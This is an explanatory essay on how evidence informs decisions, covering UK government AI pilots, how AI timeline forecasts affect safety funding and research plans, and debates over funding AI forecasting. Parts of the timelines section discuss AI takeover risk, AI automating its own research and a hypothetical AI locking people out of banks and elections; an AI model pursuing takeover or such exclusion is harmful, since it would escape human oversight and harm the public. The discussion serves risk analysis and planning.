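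The Department for Work and Pensions ran a better comparison by surveying both users and non-users of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that 3,549 staff took part. It estimates, from a statistical comparison of the two groups' answers, that Copilot raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. But according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department didn't allocate licences at random, had no data from before the trial and relied on staff's own reports. Some of the difference may have existed before anyone had a licence.

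The link between evidence and purchase is clearest for AI coding assistants, which write and explain software. A 2025 trial found that they saved each official 56 minutes a day (Markson, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). A government blog post, *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), said the results would be the "backbone" of business cases for buying the tools. Within months, GDS bought coding assistants for public-sector engineers for 700,000 pounds, starting in January 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2026), the official contracts register. It is less clear whether a poor result would have prevented the purchase. A minister who had seen the results called the technology "not an opportunity we can pass up", with 45 billion pounds at stake.

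### The legal chatbot that nobody built

Before choosing a technology, GDS and the National Archives, which holds the country's legislation and case law, checked whether the legal data were fit for AI to use. This "discovery" phase ended in April 2026. They judged the archive's data close to ready and its staff skilled enough to look after the data.

*Data maturity* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports the team's view that if it had gone straight to building a chatbot for the law, it might have been working, "with a fraction of the budget", on a problem the largest AI companies were already tackling. The team now sees a better opening for government in checking whether AI answers about the law can be trusted. It is also looking at the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI applications to outside databases and could let any chatbot draw on the official legal texts.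 The team tried this at an event with 40 lawyers, policymakers and engineers, where early evidence suggested that the connection made answers considerably better. The project has moved to an "alpha" phase, in which the team will test possible approaches.

This work looks cheaper than the Copilot pilot and more closely tied to a choice, because it compared several options before the partnership committed to one. But the remark about the chatbot is a judgement in hindsight. The team made no formal recommendation against a chatbot and does not say that anyone had planned to build one. If nobody had, the discovery phase did not prevent one from being built. Officials who follow the industry could also have pointed out that big AI companies were working on legal questions without a discovery phase. The check on the data was harder to replace, because every option the team is now considering depends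 on it.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website, and found that it saved people time. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives those tests as the reason for beginning to open the chatbot to more people. Widening access in steps makes each step a pilot for the next, as long as someone is willing to reverse it.

### A pilot that can fail

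The National Audit Office suggests that audit committees ask whether it is clear how an organisation will decide to "stop, scale or redesign" a pilot and how it will score success. Asking this at the start forces officials to settle five things. The table compares DBT's pilot with a plan that would pass the decision-relevance test.

| What the plan needs | DBT's Copilot pilot | A plan that would pass |
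|---|---|---|
| Someone who will decide | Nobody named; findings fed internal recommendations | The official who signs the licence contract |
| A date | None given for a licence decision | A month before the contract is due for renewal |
| A measure | Satisfaction and self-reported time saved | Work completed, after checking its quality |
| A comparison group | A few staff, for interviews and set tasks | Volunteers who lost a lottery for licences |
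| A result that means stop | None stated | A gain below a figure set in advance |

As an example of the last row, suppose a department has 10,000 caseworkers and can count how many cases each one closes correctly. A Copilot licence costs 200 pounds a year, about 0.5% of the cost of a caseworker's time. Managers expect Copilot to raise output by 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On that estimate, they should buy licences for everyone immediately.

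Instead, the managers randomly assign 1,000 licences among 2,000 volunteers. Caseworkers' output varies by about 30% around the average, but last year's output has a correlation of 0.8 with this year's. The trial would then measure the gain with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The managers should stop if the measured gain is below about 0.25%. This threshold is lower than the 0.5% needed to break even because they combine the trial result with their earlier, higher estimate.

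There is about a one in five chance of a result that low. If all these uncertainties follow bell curves, the pilot is worth around 90 pounds per caseworker a year, or 900,000 pounds a year for the department, before subtracting its cost. Without last year's figures, it would be worth about 670,000 pounds, so keeping that baseline adds more than 200,000 pounds. The pilot is worth nothing if the managers would buy the licences whatever the trial found.

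The trial was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.5% from no gain. Doing so reliably would take more than 20,000 people in each group, even with last year's figures. But if the true gain is close to 0.5%, it hardly matters whether the department expands or stops, because the licence costs about as much as it brings in. A pilot only needs to be large enough to guard against expensive mistakes.

This works for staff whose output is countable. For policy officials, the best substitute may be the blind-marked tasks that DBT used, with about 100 people instead of 11. Drawing lots also has very little downside when there are too few licences for everyone, and volunteers who miss out can get licences later.

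The date of a pilot matters because AI tools change quickly. The UK Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot in late 2024 and published the results in August 2025. AI models had improved a good deal by then, so its finding that Copilot was bad at spreadsheets was probably out of date before anyone could act on it. A cautious department could repeat the tests a tool failed and keep the rest of the results.

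The person who will decide may also move on. In July 2026, about six weeks after GDS published its review of the Exemplars, Andy Burnham's new government split up the science and technology department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that this raised questions about where GDS would go. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS went to the culture department, while responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. A stopping rule written down at the start would survive that kind of change better than an understanding between colleagues.

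### Skills, shared obstacles and many small pilots

Defenders of pilots can reply that this test is too narrow, because staff who take part learn to use AI and teams find out what gets in the way, whether or not the department buys anything. The National Audit Office has some sympathy for this view. It says that judging experiments by the value-for-money tests departments use for mature technology is a major flaw, because innovation takes longer and fails more often but can bring far greater benefits.

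As with medical prediction models, a few successful pilots can make up for many failed ones, but only if someone identifies the successful ones. A department also needs the money and staff to expand them, and GDS found that expansion was the slow part. More pilots would then lengthen the queue of projects waiting to expand, much as better risk scores do little for a school whose counsellors have no free time.

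Shared obstacles are a reason to run a few pilots rather than many. Suppose poor data would hold up 60% of all AI projects in government. If five departments each ran a pilot, the chance that at least one hit the problem would be 99%. The government would learn almost nothing new about it from a fiftieth pilot, though each team would spend time rediscovering it.

UK Export Finance, a government agency that supports exporters, began a pilot with 30 Copilot licences in May 2025, after the cross-government trial had finished (UK Export Finance, *How can GenerativeAI help UKEF staff work more efficiently day-to-day?*, 2025). It wanted to know how easy staff found the tool, what worked, how much time it saved, how confident they felt and whether they wanted to keep using it. If 72% of 30 people were satisfied, the same share as in DBT's pilot, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points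 either way. A result that imprecise could barely change an estimate based on the much larger trials.

The agency may have had good reasons to try Copilot itself, such as finding out whether it would work on specialised financial documents. Buying 30 licences is also a cheap way to build skills, but a department that mainly wants to build skills can train people instead. HMRC required staff to complete a 90-minute session before they received a licence, and more than 2,000 finished it within the first day.

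Many small pilots make more sense if they test different things, or if they measure the same thing in the same way so that their results can be combined. DBT's evaluators warned that their findings were not comparable with those of other departments in the cross-government trial, because each department had chosen its own aims and methods. The trial's 20,000 licences would have been enough to estimate the effect on output very precisely if the departments that could count their work had agreed on how to count it. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Treasury appointed a panel that includes IBM and the Tony Blair Institute, partly to test whether departments were sharing lessons from pilots effectively.

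Australia organised its Copilot trial in a similar way. The government evaluated the trial as a whole, and the Treasury, which took part, also carried out its own evaluation. *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* lists aims that include assessing the effect on staff productivity, which DBT had not made a key aim, and whether the department could use Copilot safely. A clear "no" on safety would presumably have ended its use. But the list doesn't give the size of productivity gain that would justify buying licences, so a small gain could have supported either buying them or not.

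## Whether AI timelines change which safety work to do

People who work on AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, have to plan partly for systems that nobody has built yet. Many of them follow AI timelines, which are probability estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under the decision-relevance test, timelines deserve this attention only if a funder, researcher or campaigner would do something different when the estimated date changes.

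### A funder who follows the wrong forecast

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, worked this out for a funder, using a model that he and a colleague had published two months earlier. In that model, which Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, describe, one funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, about 4 billion dollars. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on gaining influence over the way people develop AI. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. The more research and influence the funder has built up when AGI arrives, the likelier it is to go well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder wants to maximise

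$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here p(t), the timeline, is the probability of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. U is therefore roughly the chance of success, with later successes counting for less.

Cook compared two timelines, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one from the forecasting website Metaculus with a median of 2039. He found the best spending schedule for each, then scored both schedules under both timelines.

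| Spending schedule | Score if timelines are short | Score if timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who planned for medium timelines can raise the score by 20% by switching schedules if timelines are short, and one who planned for short timelines can raise it by 35% by switching if they are medium. (The summary at the top of Cook's post reverses these, giving 40% for the first switch and 20% for the second.) Spending too early is the worse mistake because money spent in the first few years can't grow. In a second version of the model, in which the funder builds up people and skills instead of capital, the gains are 18% and 45%.

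As with the town council, these four scores let us calculate the value of perfect information. If the funder can choose only between these two schedules, the short one is better when the chance of short timelines is above 56%. At 50%, the medium schedule is better, with an average score of 0.175. Knowing which timeline was right would raise the average to 0.1925, a gain of 10%. Judging by Cook and Corlouer's runs, which used other timelines, a gain of that size would otherwise take about $900 million in extra funding. The true value is somewhat lower because the funder could also follow a schedule between the two, but it would still justify spending a lot on forecasting.

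### Why a small change of mind gains almost nothing

Real forecasts usually move someone's credence in a timeline only a little, and Cook found little or no gain from a shift of less than 10 percentage points. Even a shift from 40% to 60% made very little difference.

This is because the funder can adjust by degrees, as a council can when it sets the height of its barrier, so the value of news again grows roughly with the square of the change in belief. If that held for changes of any size, planning on a credence that was wrong by 100 points would lower the funder's score by about 0.04, and being wrong by 10 points would lower it by a hundredth of that, about 0.2% of the score. By the same rule, news that lowered the credence in short timelines from 75% to 50% would be worth about 1.5% of the score, even though it would move the combined median from 2028 to 2030.

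Several assumptions contribute to this result. Returns to spending diminish fast. Doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's growth in research, so a schedule that is somewhat too fast or too slow does nearly as well as the best one. The funder can also choose only how fast to spend on research and influence. Someone deciding whether to found a training programme that takes ten years to produce results faces a yes-or-no choice, and a shift of 10 points could settle it if they are close to their threshold. The result also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, the funder does well on any schedule. The gains from a better schedule are largest when it is hard and the funder is wrongly confident in short timelines.

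The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer call its biggest weakness. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The largest error was probably in their estimate of the wealth available to the wider effective altruism movement. The estimate was 32.3 billion dollars, including 17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. In their model, halving the AI risk budget cuts the score from 0.317 to 0.219, a 31% loss that is about as bad as following the wrong timeline.

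Other modellers got different answers. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* found that even with an aggressive timeline, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% of capital a year. For a problem of medium difficulty, Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* recommended spending an average of about 30% a year during the 2020s if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040, and 10% if it was 2050. Readers thought the paper's 2% discount rate was too high, and a lower rate favours slower spending.

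Cook and Corlouer's three rates were all well above the 3% or less that they believed funders were spending. On their model, funders should have spent faster whatever the timeline, and needed a forecast only to decide how much faster.

The funder gained more from a short-range warning than from switching to the right long-range schedule. If the funder learned the exact date of AGI six months ahead and could spend 10% of the money in that time, the score rose by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. These results assume that the warning is perfectly reliable and that there is something useful to buy at the last minute.

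### The pace of AI in late 2026

Cook's short timeline gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, and its median year, 2027, is weeks away. Evidence about the pace of AI now comes mostly from measurements of what models can do. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, reported on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the tests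 that AI models designed for them useful.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

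Forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had hardly moved. Three months later, after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

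Some analysts think such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times what Google measured on its own. At METR's doubling rate, a gap of that size puts the companies' results about a year and a half behind the extrapolation, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

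By comparison, doubts about METR's measurements matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress. Someone whose plans depend on the date would therefore learn more from a study of how AI performs on real work than from another check on METR's task times.

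### Eighteen months

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) argued that researchers working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) could mostly ignore when AGI will arrive. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best existing idea would take about 18 months at any time. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should work on understanding the problem better, whether they have 10 years or 100. He put the equivalent cutoff for training new researchers at about five years.

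His argument is about how close AGI must be before timelines change which research to do. When he made it in 2022, most people who estimated timelines were confident that AGI was more than 18 months away, so their disagreements could not affect that choice. Forecasts have since changed, and the disagreements now affect what alignment researchers should do next. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, researchers who accept the 2022 argument should already be preparing the best methods they have. If Naam's year and a half is added to that date, most of them should continue basic research for a while longer.

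A reader objected that the date of AGI is also evidence about what kind of AI to expect. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble current models, and work on their internals will still apply. If it takes decades, someone may have invented a different design by then. Johnswentworth agreed that the design matters, but thought forecasting it directly would be more useful.

How fast AI progresses after it automates its own research is another separate question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the assessment moved him strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research makes AI progress faster and faster. He notes that companies already have a roughly twofold speed-up without running short of computing power for experiments, but that they might still run short later. A safety researcher who expects automation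 without an explosion can plan to use AI assistants for several years, while one who expects both needs working methods before automation begins.

### Policy plans and political bets

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought timelines mattered less for policy work than people supposed. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), he accepted that a one-year timeline calls for different actions from a 100-year one. But he argued that within a more reasonable range, people should do much the same things: assess the risks of AI systems more rigorously, help developers coordinate, get competent people into government and start serious regulation. He wrote that between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, but this did not help them prepare much, because they still had to analyse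 each new system and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

(A copy of the essay shared on another forum opens with the words "I no longer stand by this post". The original has no such note. The copy also withdraws its support for someone else's forecasting report, so the disavowal almost certainly comes from the person who shared the link and not from Brundage.)

In the comments on Brundage's essay, Carl Shulman pointed to interventions large enough to use up most of the available money, such as funding a leading AI developer. If AGI within ten years is twice as likely, a funder can justify paying twice as much for an intervention that helps only if AGI comes by then. Brundage replied that he would mention this as a prominent counterexample if he were rewriting the essay.

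Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further than Brundage and say enough is already known. They think the risk is too high, that a pause would help under almost any timeline, and that a plan which changes with every new forecast is probably a bad one. They complain that people drop good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner. This is a fair criticism of planning around a median date, since a project can do good in every year before AGI arrives, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving after the median.

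But even a campaigner for a pause has choices that depend on AI timelines. For example, a campaigner might be deciding which American party to specialise in persuading, and care only about who holds the presidency when the main decisions about AI are made. Republicans hold it until January 2029, and after that the chances are about even. A campaigner who would be equally persuasive with either party should choose the Republicans under any timeline. One who would be 50% more effective with Democrats should choose them only if the chance that the main decisions come before 2029 is below 20%. A forecast could therefore change only the second campaigner's choice.

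Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, blames policy organisations for not using forecasts. He describes a pipeline from prediction through strategy to advocacy, with almost nobody working on strategy. In his view, campaigners in 2023 and 2024 failed to foresee that AI's growing economic importance would turn governments against safety rules, or that identifying closely with one party would put their gains at risk when the other took office. Because AI policy changes only in short windows, after a serious misuse or a wave of job losses, organisations need to prepare for a particular window. A group that expects job losses to come first should ally itself with unions now, and accept that it may become almost irrelevant if it has guessed wrong.

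We can learn little about AI timelines from these failures, because a perfect forecast of when AGI would arrive would not have predicted that a party would lose office. Leicht's strategy may also depend less on prediction than he suggests. Suppose one of three equally likely crises will occur, and a specialist organisation has a 30% chance of shaping the response to the crisis it prepared for and no chance with the others. If three organisations each prepare for a different crisis, there is a 30% chance that one of them shapes the response, whichever crisis occurs. If all three prepare for the same crisis, the overall chance that at least one succeeds is about 22%. The organisations would need to agree on who prepares for which crisis, but not on which one is coming.

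### Whether effort pays more if AGI comes soon

A scenario can deserve more attention than its probability suggests if work on it does more good. The newsletter Multiplier applies this to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that, but they would do no policy work while studying. Whether to take it depends on how important decisions about AI are in each period.

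| How the years are weighted | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the decisions | 15 | 45 | 60 | 63 |
| Importance and leverage | 44 | 43 | 87 | 60 |

The first row uses estimates by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the other 40% of the importance after 2036, when the degree would no longer matter. On his figures, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The second row also accounts for leverage, meaning how much a person's work can change the outcome. Multiplier counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work from 2029 to 2036, since fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. With that weighting, the degree comes out far behind.

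Multiplier took the factor of three from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says the figure may be totally wrong. But the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure, because on Greenblatt's weights the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as later work.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the opposing case. If AI arrives later, safety researchers and governments will have had more time to prepare, and money will have had time to grow. Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Two of its researchers estimated the chance of a near-best future in that case. One put it at 0.21 if AI automates its own research in 2027 and 0.27 if that happens in 2035, while the other put it at 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates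 differ by a factor of four or five, but the choice between scenarios depends on the ratio of the chances at the two dates, and both researchers' estimates favour 2035, by 29% and 54%. One of the researchers acknowledges that the components of these estimates are mostly guesses.

Someone can use these figures to work out how likely the 2027 scenario must be before they should prepare for it. Suppose success is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 scenario. A researcher whose work would cut the risk of takeover three times as much in the 2027 scenario should prepare for 2027 if its probability is above roughly a third. A funder whose money would cut the risk equally in both should do so only if the probability is above about 60%. Raising the forecast for 2027 from 50% to 80% would therefore change the funder's plans but not the researcher's. Forethought similarly advises experienced people who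 can start work immediately to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

### Defences that help at any date

Resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it, may be worth building under almost any forecast, like the raisable flood wall that robust decision-making favoured. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and all three still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology does.

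The case for resilience work depends least on AI forecasts where the danger is already present. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, report that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Suppose a water company could pay $2 million for equipment that lets staff run its pumps by hand if its AI control system fails, and that this would prevent a $20 million loss. The equipment is worth buying if the chance of such a failure over the equipment's lifetime is above 10%. If engineers put the chance at 15% with the company's current AI, a forecast of more powerful and dangerous AI can only strengthen the case. If the equipment cost $8 million, the threshold would be 40%, and the company would need to know what sort of AI to expect.

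Resilience also takes time to build. A company can install manual controls in a year, but reforming a regulator or a health system may take a decade. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027 and progress then speeds up sharply, the slower reforms will come too late to help with the first shocks. Someone with short timelines should still favour resilience, but start with software patches, backups and emergency plans.

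Kapoor and colleagues' case also depends on a different kind of forecast, that superintelligence will not remove the obstacles that slow AI's effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. If that forecast is wrong, better institutions may offer little protection, and money for resilience would do more good in alignment research. They are testing the forecast by regularly giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, a funder who had divided a budget between resilience and alignment would have a reason to change the split, whatever date forecasters were giving for AGI.

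## Paying for AI forecasts: questions, users and results

Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have spent heavily on forecasting, much of it about AI. In 2026, people in the movement argued over whether this spending had improved any decisions. The argument started with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post by someone who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year.

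The author estimates that the movement has spent nearly 100 million dollars on forecasting. Some of it paid for websites where people make forecasts, such as Metaculus, and tens of millions went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better. The author thinks donors started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve, as blockchain enthusiasts do. Spending on other causes has produced results, such as the roughly 200,000 lives that one malaria charity has saved. The author sees little sign that any forecast has led to a demonstrably better decision, and says that donors who back long shots have to stop when the big successes don't arrive.

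That standard is stricter than the one decision analysts use, since they would accept a reasonable estimate of the gain. According to a commenter on the post, the funder Coefficient Giving gave out $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025. If the forecasts it paid for informed $1 billion of other spending on AI, they would be worth their cost if they made that spending 1.6% more effective. If only a tenth of the billion depended on forecasts, that tenth would have to become 16% more effective. The dispute is largely about how much spending depends on forecasts and how much more effective they make it, and nobody knows either quantity.

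### What the institute can show

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, agreed in the comments that forecasting research had had much less impact than he had hoped, but he thought it had done more good than the post suggested. He listed decisions and debates that he believes the institute has influenced.

| What Rosenberg says the institute influenced | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
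|---|---|---|
| AI companies' policies on scaling up their models | The institute's published work on AI and biological risk | Which rules changed, and whether they got better |
| Senior US national security officials | ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters | Who used the results, and for what |
| A funder's call for new AI benchmarks | The call cites the institute's forecasting tournament | Whether the funder would have issued it anyway |
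| Public debate about AI | Citations in official reports and major newspapers | Whether any reader acted differently |

The company policies, which set out what safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more dangerous, would be the most important example if the institute's work did affect them. Rosenberg says its work on biological and cyber risk has affected important decisions, but that he can't share many of the details. The companies probably consulted the institute, since they could easily contradict a false claim. But a company can commission a forecast and then adopt the policy it had already planned.

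The institute could also have made the policies worse. One critic argued that its advice may have weakened them because superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction ludicrously low. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists had mostly agreed about the biological and cyber risks on which the institute advises. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, though both groups could be wrong.

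The claim about national security is vaguer. Rosenberg says senior officials took an interest when ForecastBench suggested that AI would soon match the best human forecasters. He describes this as officials using forecasts, but he doesn't name a decision the forecasts informed.

The call for benchmark proposals is the best of the four examples. Forecasters in the tournament predicted that AI models would soon max out most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability. The tournament also showed that progress on these tests wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament had played a part. The finding was therefore relevant to a choice the funder had to make. But a citation can't show how much the finding mattered, and people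 who worked with benchmarks could probably see for themselves that models were outgrowing the tests.

Rosenberg thinks donors should compare the institute with think tanks and with groups that publish data for everyone, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to trace. But he says most evaluations of those organisations have disappointed him. If nobody has measured what think tanks achieve, donors can't use the comparison to judge whether forecasting is worth funding.

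The institute has shown its confidential case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the impact. Outsiders could learn something too if each client recorded its plans before seeing a forecast and its actions afterwards. The institute could then publish the share of clients that changed their plans, without naming any of them.

Coefficient Giving has seen more of this private evidence than most people, and it has closed its Forecasting Fund. This is a bad sign for the field, but a weak one, because Coefficient Giving can still fund forecasting through its other programmes. The post's author doesn't expect its forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. Coefficient Giving also says on the fund's page that its own grantmakers use forecasts.

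Rosenberg also has criticisms, including that both superforecasters and typical experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. A company that relied on them could have prepared its safeguards too late. He thinks forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research explaining the reasons for them, which doesn't exist on most major topics. The institute has also found few experts who expect AI to transform society as quickly as the heads of AI companies do, so it has struggled to set up a fair contest between the two views. He says forecasters still struggle to fit their predictions about policies to decision-makers' needs.

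### Questions that officials have not asked

The director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting projects and workshops for governments and companies, thinks this last problem is the main one. The director used to be a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury and led its team on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. In the director's experience, forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and much less time finding out what officials have to decide. Many senior officials don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools told the director that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted a probability.

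This complicates both forecasting and the decision-relevance test, which starts with someone who can name their options. A forecaster who asks these officials which decision to inform may not get a usable answer.

Officials may also never see the forecast. The director says if an adviser puts a raw percentage in a paper for a minister, the minister's office will probably send it back as too technical. Some ministers the director worked with couldn't read a graph properly. The British government closed its internal forecasting market and American intelligence agencies ended theirs, so giving officials probabilities evidently doesn't ensure that they will keep using them.

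The director thinks forecasts are most useful when two people in the same room discover that theirs differ by 40 percentage points, a disagreement that words like "likely" and "possible" can hide. In the director's view, a small gain in accuracy matters much less. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which has funded several forecasting projects, made a similar point in the comments on the post. The grantmaker knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one.

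The flood council can calculate the value of finding out why its forecasters disagree. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.5. The average is 0.3, so the council doesn't build the barrier. A slightly better forecast of 0.32 wouldn't change that decision. But suppose the council asks both engineers to explain their estimates and learns that one of them used an old map. If each was equally likely to be the one with the old map, the council is equally likely to end up believing 0.1 and losing $2.5 million on average, or believing 0.5, building the barrier and losing $10 million. Its expected loss falls from $7.5 million to $6.25 million, so the conversation is worth $1.25 million.

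The conversation produces a gain only because the threshold of 0.4 lies between the two estimates. If the engineers had said 0.01 and 0.39, it would have produced no gain, even though those estimates are almost as far apart.

Asking colleagues for a number takes minutes, so this benefit is a better argument for training officials than for funding platforms or tournaments. The director agrees. The team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials wanted forecasting workshops, and so did the Bank of England, but the director couldn't find a funder to cover the costs, including six months of procurement. The director has an interest in this argument because the Swift Centre sells such workshops. But the centre earns most of its income from clients, who presumably expect something for their money. As with Hubbard's clients, nobody has compared their decisions with those of similar organisations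 that didn't pay.

Some users need the number itself. An economist who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science experiments wrote in the comments that she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to choose its size. If researchers expect a programme to raise an outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 400 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. If the true effect is 0.1, they need nearly 1,600, and a study with 400 would miss it about 70% of the time. A forecast that corrected their expectation would change how many people they recruit, which they have to decide anyway.

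The post's author had suggested just asking three smart people. The economist replied that this would also be forecasting, and that five forecasts give much of the benefit of a crowd. By her figures, averaging a group's forecasts cuts the squared error by about 60%, and simple adjustments cut the remaining error by another 60%. Researchers can therefore get most of the accuracy without a large platform.

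### Measuring how much a question matters

The institute had tried to find better questions a few years earlier. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started with whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a fall in world population below 5,000) by 2100, and looked for earlier events that would change people's answer.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The team offered $1,000 for the best questions. Staff then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut a substantial part of some country's population out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, housing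 or the internet.

Eight superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick judgements, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to draw up a short list. The superforecasters then considered the short list more carefully, together with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Seven or eight of them answered each question. The researchers could then compare 13 of their own questions with 10 from the platforms.

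For each event c, a forecaster gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of extinction, U, if it did. The chance of extinction if it didn't happen follows from these, because the two have to average out to the forecaster's present estimate. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(c)\,D(q_1,p)+P(\text{not }c)\,D(q_0,p)}{H(p)}$$

where p is the present probability of extinction, q₁ is the probability if the event happens and q₀ is the probability if it doesn't. D measures how far a new probability q is from the old one:

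$$D(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) measures the forecaster's current uncertainty about extinction. The score is the share of that uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

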